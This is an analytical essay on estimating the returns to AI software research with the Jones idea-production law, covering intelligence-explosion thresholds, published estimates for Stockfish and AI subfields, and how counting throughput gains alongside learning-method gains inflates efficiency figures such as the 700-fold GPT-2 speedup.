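# How counting speedups together with learning improvements changes estimates of the returns to AI software research

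## The returns parameter and why its threshold is one

Artificial intelligence improves partly because companies buy more and better chips, and partly because researchers write better software: the code, algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a given stock of chips can achieve. AI systems now do a growing share of this research themselves. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these figures, which come from Anthropic itself, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

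Suppose the share reaches 100% and the supply of chips stops growing on the same day. The AI systems look for ways to make AI software more efficient. Each improvement lets the same chips support a larger or more capable workforce of AI researchers, which then starts on the next improvement. But the easy improvements go first, so the next one takes more work to find. The time between improvements could therefore shrink or grow.

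*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses Ajeya Cotra's terms for the two possible outcomes. In a "foom", improving AI software by some percentage increases what the AI researchers then produce by a larger percentage, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the increase is by a smaller percentage, and progress slows. A foom on a fixed stock of chips is a software intelligence explosion. In the standard model, the outcome depends on a single ratio, the returns to research, written r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

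### The Jones law

The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines. It reads:

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is efficiency, so if A rises from 1 to 10, a job that needed ten chips now needs one. The left-hand side, g_A, is the yearly growth rate of A in natural logarithms, so a doubling in a year counts as 0.69 and a tripling as 1.10. I is research input, meaning everything that goes into producing software progress, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

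The exponent λ describes how much extra research speeds up progress at a given moment. With λ = 1, doubling the research input doubles the pace of progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling it raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because the added researchers duplicate each other's work or because some problems can't be started until others are solved. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a research team of constant size can achieve. With β = 0, progress gets no harder, and a team of constant size produces steady exponential growth indefinitely.

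The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. A high r means that extra research produces large gains relative to how fast good ideas become harder to find.

### Reading r from two growth rates

Nobody observes λ or β directly. What researchers usually have is a record of efficiency and a record of research effort, and under one condition these are enough to find r. Take logarithms of both sides of the Jones law and differentiate with respect to time:

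growth rate of g_A = λ · g_I − β · g_A

Now suppose that efficiency and research input each grow at a constant rate, which economists call balanced growth. If g_A is constant, its own growth rate is zero, so λ · g_I = β · g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The returns parameter r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If research input grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 5%, r is 0.5.

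The method goes back to *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with research results across industries, products and firms. For the US economy as a whole, it measured efficiency by total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and research input by research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. With λ set to 1, it estimated β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gets a similar answer by dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research input. From 1948 to 2014 these were 1.41% and 5.15% a year, for a ratio of 0.27. The US figure is uncertain, however, because when Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data, they got an r of about 0.25 but could not rule out that this measure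 of research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

Ideas can get harder to find while r is still far above 1, because r depends on how much harder they get for each unit of progress. Moore's law is an example. Bloom and colleagues found that chipmakers need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to achieve each doubling of chip density, so ideas in that industry have become harder to find. But research productivity in semiconductors was falling by only about 7% a year while the chips were improving by 35% a year. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* therefore puts β for Moore's law at 0.2, which gives an r of 5 if λ = 1. It puts β for the aggregate economy at 3.4, which the later version lowered to 3.1.

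Dividing the growth rates works only near balanced growth, as the equation above shows. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and research input grows by 20% a year. If efficiency is growing by 30% a year, the ratio is 1.5. The pace of progress is then falling by 10% a year toward its sustainable level of 20%, but the two averages don't show this. Simple division therefore overestimates r when progress is slowing down and underestimates it when progress is speeding up. The error can be large. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues found that simple division gave roughly three times the value of a proper fit.

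### Where the threshold comes from

So far research input has grown for outside reasons, such as companies hiring more people. Full automation changes this, since the researchers are now the software. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In symbols, I = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. The proportionality is an assumption, and a more natural one for some kinds of efficiency than for others. Putting it into the Jones law gives

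g_A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and uses up good ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Together, these effects multiply the pace by 2^(λ−β), which is greater than one exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. When r equals 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

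*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the condition as requiring that each doubling of cumulative research input make AI at least twice as efficient, to sustain the next doubling. Published central estimates of r for software range from 0.8 to 4, so they fall on both sides of the threshold of one.

For a case above the threshold, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. Then r is 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. To turn this into a date one needs the length of the first doubling, which Chan and colleagues set at 4.5 months, from recent estimates of how fast software alone improves the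 efficiency of training. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and the first nine together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, r is 0.8, which is below the threshold. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 75 months, a little over six years, and progress is then running at less than a third of its original pace. Efficiency has still risen 512-fold on the same chips, and it keeps rising, roughly with the fifth power of time.

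The table sets these two cases beside two others. Every row starts with a doubling of 4.5 months and follows efficiency through nine doublings.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Final pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 months | 5.7 times |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 40.5 months | the same |
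| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% | 75 months | 0.29 times |

The top two rows have the same r but different speeds. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, a tenfold increase in pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

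Historical data are not much help in choosing between such pairs, because any λ and β with the right ratio fit equally well on a balanced growth path. The two series in the American productivity data are so closely correlated (0.974) that Erdil and colleagues estimate 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

The 17 months follow from these parameters only if nothing else slows progress. The doublings in that calculation get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months, after which efficiency would be infinite, an impossible result. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that chips can operate only so fast, researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. They add that economists have tested laws of this kind on growth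 rates of a few percent a year, while the calculation applies one to growth hundreds of times faster. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. If a million AI researchers were all waiting for the same chips to test their ideas, the variable I would be a poor measure of research input. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress does not greatly reduce the computing power that experiments need.

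The threshold of 1 also depends on the stock of chips staying fixed. Erdil and colleagues work through a growth model in which research runs on capital and the economy reinvests its output in more capital. In that model, the condition for explosive growth is r + α > 1, where α is the exponent on capital in production. If α is 0.4, for example, the threshold for r falls to 0.6. A value of r below 1 therefore counts against an explosion from software alone, but it doesn't rule out one in which the supply of chips also grows.

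### What the efficiency series contains

The derivations treat A as a single quantity, but engineers and researchers can get more out of a chip in quite different ways.

Language models use an operation called attention to relate each word of a text to the others. Suppose an engineer rewrites the attention kernel, the small program that carries out this operation on a chip, so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. The training run performs the same calculations and produces the same model, but it takes 80 days instead of 100. This is a throughput gain (S), an increase in the useful computation a given chip does in an hour. Here S is 100/80, or 1.25.

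Now suppose a researcher improves the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of training examples, so that the model reaches the same capability in half as many steps. The chips run no faster, but training takes half the computation. This reduction in the computation that a given capability requires is called a learning-method gain (H), and here H is 2.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by both gains. A company that makes both improvements can do with its existing chips what would previously have taken 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 times as many. This is sensible for counting resources, and Epoch AI's account of software progress likewise groups training techniques, architectures and the implementation of algorithms together.

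An estimate of r divides growth in software by growth in research input, so it depends on what each series counts. Suppose the company made both improvements in one year, while its research input grew by 0.80 in natural logarithms. A software series that includes both gains grew by 0.92, which gives an r of 1.15. A series that includes only the better optimiser grew by 0.69, which gives 0.87. The choice of software series therefore determines whether the estimate is above or below the threshold of one.

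The series for research input has the same weakness. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base. Since input growth is the denominator of r, faster growth in the count gives a lower r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) instead averages the growth rates of three inputs (human researchers, experimental compute and the computing power that runs AI systems for research), weighting each by its share of spending.

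## Existing estimates and how they were made

The main estimates of r for software come from Erdil and colleagues, who applied the Jones law to five kinds of program. One is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Two are AI systems, one for computer vision, which learns to recognise images, and one for reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. The other two are older mathematical tools: SAT solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, and linear programming software, which finds the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops.

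| Software | Efficiency series | Research input series | Growth ratio | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Playing strength converted into computing time, 255 measurements | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency, doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed to learn, halving every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
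| SAT solvers | Running speed, doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Running speed, doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The growth ratio comes from simple division, while the central estimate comes from a fuller method. For Stockfish, the two are on opposite sides of 1. The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals, so under the method used, r has a 90% probability of being inside them.

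### Four estimators

Because the growth ratio is reliable only near balanced growth, Erdil and colleagues compare it with three methods that use the Jones law itself. Over any period, the law implies

A_end^β − A_start^β = β · θ · (I^λ added up over the period)

Two measurements of efficiency and the research input between them give one equation. The law has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so finding them takes at least three such equations, or at least four if the law includes random noise.

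Linear regression works with the logarithm of the law:

log g_A = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I

This is a straight-line relationship, and standard software can find the values of β and λ that fit it best. But the method fails if efficiency stalls or falls, because its growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, for example, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression on it. The method also needs measurements close enough together that research input hardly changes between them.

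Maximum likelihood allows for bad years by adding noise to the law, then picks the parameters under which the observed record is most probable. But someone has to specify the form of the noise. Erdil and colleagues try several specifications and report that seemingly small differences between them change the estimates of λ, β and r substantially.

Bayesian updating uses the same noisy law but starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that represents beliefs held before seeing the data. The data then narrow this distribution. With hundreds of measurements, the prior hardly matters and the result matches maximum likelihood. The method can also produce an answer from a single measurement, but that answer depends heavily on the prior.

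### Stockfish

Stockfish is a chess engine, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves and judges the positions they lead to. Developers propose changes, called patches, and test them on a distributed platform called Fishtest. The project also estimates each new version's gain in Elo, the standard rating scale for chess players.

Erdil and colleagues convert Elo points into efficiency using the Stockfish project's own figures for how much stronger the engine gets when it runs faster. They treat a gain of ΔE points as equivalent to running exp(ΔE/143) times as fast, so doubling the speed is worth about 99 points, and a gain of 10 points counts as a 7% improvement in efficiency.

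This conversion treats every source of playing strength alike. Suppose one patch makes the code run 7% faster, while another leaves the speed unchanged but gains 10 Elo points by improving how the engine evaluates positions. Both enter the series as a 7% improvement. Erdil and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of patch, so their r for Stockfish applies to both kinds combined.

Separating throughput gains from better search and evaluation would also require measuring each version's speed on the same machine. If a new version gains 50 points, its total efficiency gain is a factor of exp(50/143), or 1.42. If it also runs 10% faster, a factor of 1.10 comes from throughput and the remaining factor of 1.29 comes from better search and evaluation. Repeating this for every version would split the efficiency series into two, one for each source.

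Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of tests Fishtest completes each day. Each test needs a developer's idea and the computing power to try it, so the count combines labour with experimental compute. The count leaves out research done elsewhere, such as the work on neural networks that Stockfish later drew on.

These data are rich enough for maximum likelihood estimation, which gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Their ratio is the 0.83 in the table. Doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 28%. If research on the engine grew in step with the engine's own efficiency, progress would slow by about 6% with each doubling. But the estimated ratio is only 1.2 standard errors below 1, so the data are also compatible with acceleration.

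Stockfish is the only software case in which Erdil and colleagues could check whether their measure of research input matters. They rejected the hypothesis that it has no effect (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and used it to predict the rest. The version that included research input gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high as the version without it, which they describe as only a slight advantage. Neither result establishes the direction of causation. If people contribute more to the project when progress looks promising, for example, the estimated effect of research input could include progress that would have happened anyway. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

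The growth ratio of 2.4 for Stockfish is too high. It comes from dividing the 55% yearly growth in efficiency by the 23% yearly growth in tests. With the fitted parameters, a 23% yearly increase in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only 0.825 × 23%, or 19%, and Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast as that. On this reading, it was using up a stock of easy improvements, and the growth ratio includes those gains as if growth in research had produced them.

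The error would eventually disappear, but how quickly depends on λ. Near the balanced path, the equation for the growth of g_A implies that the gap between actual and sustainable growth closes at a yearly rate of λ · g_I. For Stockfish this is 0.39 × 0.23, or about 9% a year, so the gap takes nearly eight years to halve, and the record is only about a decade long. The ratio is more reliable when λ is large or research input grows quickly. Erdil and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if input keeps rising, the growth ratio approaches the true r as λ becomes very large.

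In 2020 Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, a method called NNUE, and its measured efficiency rose abruptly. This jump counts in full towards the 55% growth rate, and so towards the growth ratio of 2.4. The maximum likelihood fit also needs an assumption about noise. Under a normal distribution, so large a jump would be nearly impossible, and assuming one can bias the estimates of β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore chose a distribution that allows rare, large improvements. The fit can then treat NNUE mostly as chance rather than as the expected result of the tests that came before it. Even so, jumps of this size are uncommon in histories simulated from the fitted model.

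Erdil and colleagues also chose the 80% cut-off in the prediction test so that the jump would fall in the part of the record used for fitting. When the jump was left out of that part, both versions of the model gave jumps almost no probability. Which version then predicted the later data better depended on which happened to allow slightly larger surprises, and had little to do with research input. Erdil and colleagues give no estimate of r with the jump removed. One such event in a decade is little evidence of how often research produces them, and the standard error of 0.15 does not cover that uncertainty.

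### One growth rate per field

For each of the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate from earlier work, not a series of measurements. They compared this rate with the number of different people who had published on the subject according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers. These author counts miss contributions from neighbouring fields.

Because they had only one observation, they used Bayesian updating. Their prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. After the update, the interval for computer vision runs from 0.82 to 2.42. The separate exponents remain very uncertain, with λ for vision ranging from 0.29 to 6.02 and β from 0.22 to 4.05.

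One number can narrow r this much partly because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which efficiency and research input typically grow together at steady rates. Under that assumption the growth ratio is informative about r, and the Bayesian medians are close to it. The median is 1.44 for vision, where the growth ratio is 1.45, and 1.58 for reinforcement learning, where the ratio is 1.66. The medians are therefore not much of a check on the growth ratio. If efficiency in one of these fields was growing far faster than research could sustain, as in Stockfish, a single average would not show it.

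In computer vision, the average growth rate of efficiency is not enough to determine r. A doubling every nine months for ten years multiplies efficiency about 10,000-fold, an average growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms. Efficiency may have grown by 0.92 every year, in which case r is 1.45 whatever the value of λ. Or growth may have fallen steadily from 1.30 a year to 0.55, which gives the same average. In that case r is roughly 1.3 if λ is 1, and roughly 1.1 if λ is 0.39 as in chess. The average also cannot show that the Jones law is wrong, because the law has three free parameters and can reproduce any single growth rate exactly.

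This matters more in some fields than in others. The table implies that the number of authors grew at a rate of about 0.64 a year in vision, 0.08 in SAT solving and 0.07 in linear programming. If λ were 0.39 in all three, a gap between actual and sustainable growth would halve in under three years in vision but would take about 21 years in SAT solving, as long as the whole period of the data. The growth ratio is therefore a better guide to r in vision than in the other two fields.

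All four median estimates of r exceed 1, but the intervals for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming include 1. The interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28, so by the paper's own figures r is above 1 there with more than 95% probability. Epoch AI wrote in its summary of the research that the finding of medians above 1 is not statistically significant, which is true of the first three areas but not of SAT solvers.

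The SAT interval still deserves less confidence than its width suggests. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. Progress also varied widely between SAT problems. These doubts alone would not bring r down to 1, since even a doubling time of four years would leave the growth ratio at about 2.1. Slow growth in the number of authors is a more serious problem, because it could cause an error at least as large as the one in chess.

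Epoch AI gives most weight to Stockfish, because it has the best data, and calls the result weak evidence against a foom. Taking all five cases together, Epoch still considers it very plausible that r for software is above 1. It is hard to choose which case to trust, because Stockfish is a chess engine, which is very different from a language model, and the fields closest to modern AI have only one data point each.

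Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the approach to language models in 2025, again using publications to measure research input. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They list the 90% intervals without labels, but the interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and those for vision and reinforcement learning appear to be 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, respectively. Only the language model interval excludes 1.

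In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still used these figures as their main evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adjusts estimates of r for factors they leave out, and also concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. But the estimates for language models, vision and reinforcement learning each compare an average rate of progress with a count of publications. Ho and Whitfill also made a separate calculation from one company's staff and computing power.

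### Applying the law to an automated workforce

Even a precise value of r would describe only research as people have done it so far. The software cases extend the Jones law somewhat beyond the growth rates of a few percent a year at which economists have tested it. In vision, the growth ratio implies that the number of authors rose nearly 600-fold in ten years. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario, the automated workforce grows by a similar factor, 512, but about seven times as quickly.

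The law gives much stranger results if one includes the arrival of the automated workforce, which that scenario leaves out. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Such companies now employ thousands, so suppose research input rises a thousandfold at once. With λ = 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, progress becomes about 16,000 times as fast, and efficiency doubles in 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. With the λ of 0.39 from Stockfish, progress becomes 15 times as fast, and efficiency doubles in nine days.

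Chan and colleagues don't forecast either result, and 12 minutes is absurd when a single large training run can take three months or more. The law produces the 12-minute figure because it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Under the law, doubling the number of researchers always raises the pace by the same proportion, whether there are a hundred or a hundred million.

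Some limits would apply only while people still do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people supply an amount of labour L, then research capacity stays below

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

however much computing power is available. Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity can never exceed 100 times what the people could achieve alone. At 99% the limit is 10,000 times, and it goes to infinity as α approaches 1.

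*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a limit on R&D that remains after full automation. Two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would, whereas two factory teams can make twice as many goods. Extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into different useful parts, done at the same time and combined. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

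Trammell describes two reasons why AI research cannot be split up without limit. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and decide who works on what. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once, when automation arrives. Further increases would have to come from more research.

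A simple way to include this in the Jones law is to assume that the ceiling on how much research input can work in parallel rises with efficiency as A^φ, while the workforce still grows in proportion to A. If φ is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and the original threshold still applies. If φ is below 1, the ceiling eventually falls below the workforce, and substituting it for I gives a growth rate proportional to A^(φλ−β). Progress then accelerates only if φ · r is greater than 1.

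With r = 1.39, for example, φ has to exceed 0.72 for progress to accelerate. At φ = 0.9, it accelerates more gently than in the original model. At 0.72, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and below 0.72 its growth slows down. These outcomes closely match the three cases Trammell distinguishes: an explosion at the usual speed, a slower explosion, and faster growth that does not keep accelerating.

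An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, because a ceiling can only reduce effective research input. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion, because the outcome also depends on φ. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in coordinating them. If so, past data are unlikely to be enough to estimate φ, because the history of vision research or SAT solving would show little sign of a ceiling even if the ceiling were low for a workforce of millions.

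Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers could also become more intelligent and more varied in how they think, and neither change shows up in a count of researchers. He argues that r alone cannot establish whether or when this explosion will happen, and that hardly anyone has studied the missing parameter.

He proposes measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and comparing how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what size additional agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of using up good ideas, because a larger group also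 works through the easy improvements sooner.

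## What an efficiency series counts depends on its unit

Erdil and colleagues measure progress in SAT solvers by running speed, so that series includes gains from faster code. They measure progress in reinforcement learning by the amount of experience needed, which faster code does not change. The two values of r therefore cover different kinds of progress, although they appear side by side as estimates of the same quantity.

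Records of progress in language models differ in the same way. Research papers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The table compares this unit with five others. Each row assumes a fixed result, such as a model with a given test score. "Yes" means the change at the head of the column reduces the number of units needed to reach that result. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum calculating speed that a program achieves.

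| Unit | Better kernel | Lower-precision numbers | Higher utilisation | New chip | Better optimiser or architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wall-clock time on fixed hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it computes more per dollar | Yes |
| Training samples | No | No | No | No | Only if the model learns more from each sample |
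| Price per token | If the seller passes the saving on | If the seller passes the saving on | If the seller passes the saving on | If the seller passes the saving on | If the model is also cheaper to run |

The first four changes don't alter a FLOP count because they affect only how quickly the chips calculate. A lower-precision format, for example, stores each number in fewer bits, so a chip can perform more operations per second, but the total number of operations stays the same. A better optimiser or architecture lowers the count by reducing the number of steps or the operations in each step.

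The attention kernel and optimiser from the earlier example therefore give a combined gain of 2 when measured in operations or training samples, but 2.5 when measured in days, chip-hours or dollars.

A new chip can reduce the chip-hours needed to train a model without reducing the cost in dollars. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The run took 90 minutes on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, or 12 chip-hours, and cost about $20. On eight of the newer H100 chips, a closely related program takes 45 minutes, or 6 chip-hours. But an H100 rented for about $3.44 an hour in 2024, so the faster run would have cost about $21.

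Price per token (a word or a piece of one) measures the cost of running a model rather than training it. Prices also depend on profit margins, so a company in a price war can cut them without any technical improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes one attempt to correct for this, which used only open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was around 3× a year. This excludes the effect of new chips but still includes better kernels, lower precision and higher utilisation. The figure is close to estimates of progress in training, but those count operations, so the agreement is weak evidence for either.

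### How throughput gets into a count of operations

A FLOP series leaves out throughput only if someone has counted the operations. One way to do so is to work from the model's design. Training takes about six operations for each token of text and each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model, so the total is

6 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × passes through the dataset

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reproduces an entry from Epoch AI's database that applies this formula to GPT-2. With 1.5 billion parameters and 20 passes over about 10.7 billion tokens, training took about 1.9 × 10^21 operations. The calculation does not include kernels or utilisation. The main uncertainty is the number of passes, which OpenAI did not report. Epoch considers 12 the most likely value but uses 20, which it considers roughly the average of the possible values. With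 12, the total would be 40% lower.

If a company doesn't publish its model's size or the amount of training text, outsiders have to work from the hardware instead:

number of chips × training time × maximum speed per chip × utilisation

They often have to guess the last factor too, especially for recent models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes estimates of training computation since 2024 as uncertain.

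Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips in 100 days at a utilisation of 25%. Five years later, its engineers have raised utilisation to 50%, and the company trains an equally capable model in 50 days with the same chips and learning methods. Both runs took the same number of operations. But an analyst who assumes a utilisation of 40% for both will calculate that the second run took half as many, and conclude that better algorithms doubled training efficiency. Any other value assumed for both runs gives the same error. Over five years, the false doubling adds 0.14 a year to the growth rate of efficiency.

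Number formats cause a similar error. Chips designed for 8-bit numbers process them about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If an analyst applies the 16-bit speed to a run that used 8-bit numbers, the estimate will undercount the operations, and the undercount will look like an improvement in algorithms.

Throughput work can also go uncounted as software progress. New chips are often harder to keep busy, because memory and the connections between chips don't speed up as much as arithmetic. The H100's maximum speed for 16-bit numbers is about 3.2 times the A100's, yet Karpathy's training recipe ran only about twice as fast on it. Applying the six-operations rule to 124 million parameters and 10 billion tokens gives a utilisation of about 55% on the A100s and 35% on the H100s, although the two programs were not identical. Keeping utilisation at 55% would have taken extra engineering. As *The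 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, the statistics count work that only keeps utilisation level on faster chips as growth in computing power rather than software progress.

Experiments avoid both errors. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, changed one component at a time, and compared the operations needed to reach the same result. Because they ran the training themselves, they didn't have to guess utilisation. Their measure includes only gains from learning methods, but it covers only the components they tested.

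### The 700-fold GPT-2 figure

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed for a given capability, but a footnote suggests training time as a simple way to measure it. The footnote gives a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A July note on AI agents as optimisers (METR 2026) uses the same factor, but for the fall in computation required. The paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems.

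The number appears to come from Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's authors. In an April analysis of a public training contest, METR (2026) gives his estimate as a 707-fold speedup in wall-clock time on fixed hardware. METR says this includes throughput gains such as bf16, a 16-bit number format, and FlashAttention, an attention kernel that moves less data in and out of memory. So the figure excludes new chips but counts better kernels and lower precision together with better learning methods.

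Figures in the same analysis can be used to roughly separate gains in learning methods from gains in throughput. It reports that Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, working separately, both found that the operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing the total factor of 707 by this range leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for throughput. In yearly growth rates, learning methods contribute 0.47 to 0.53 to the total of 0.94, and throughput contributes 0.41 to 0.47.

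Close to half of the growth in the 700-fold figure therefore comes from throughput. Using that figure as the growth rate of efficiency under the paper's definition would make r 1.8 to 2 times too high. The paper uses the figure only as an illustration and lists other estimates in its review of the evidence.

Most of the throughput gain probably comes from the number format. Higher utilisation alone could explain a factor of 17 only if the original program used less than 6% of the chip's maximum speed. But an H100's maximum speed in bf16 is about 15 times its maximum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so if Whitfill's baseline is a 32-bit program running on modern chips, the switch to bf16 could account for nearly all of the gain. The TPU v3 chips that OpenAI rented from Google in 2019 already multiplied matrices in bf16, so the original training run had that advantage too. With a 32-bit baseline,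 some of the 707-fold speedup would therefore be progress over a program that nobody ran in 2019.

Other figures for GPT-2 look similar but measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Total improvement | Includes throughput gains? | Includes new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill | 2019–2026 | Time on fixed hardware | 707× | Yes | No |
| Whitfill; Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Operations | about 27× to 41× | No | No |
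| Karpathy | 2019–2026 | Dollars | about 600× | Yes | Yes |
| Gundlach | 2019–2024 | Dollars | about 75× | Yes | Yes |

Karpathy's figure, which Willison (2026) reproduces, compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model with that of a recent run of his own. OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 devices for a week, which cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat the model's average score on a set of 22 tests with three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by about 2.5× a year, almost the same rate as Whitfill's, but this includes falling compute prices.

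Gundlach puts the cost of training the largest GPT-2 at $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced the model for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the cost reduction to chips that compute more per dollar, a factor of about 3 to better training text and fewer repeated passes through it, and the remaining factor of about 2.25 to throughput.

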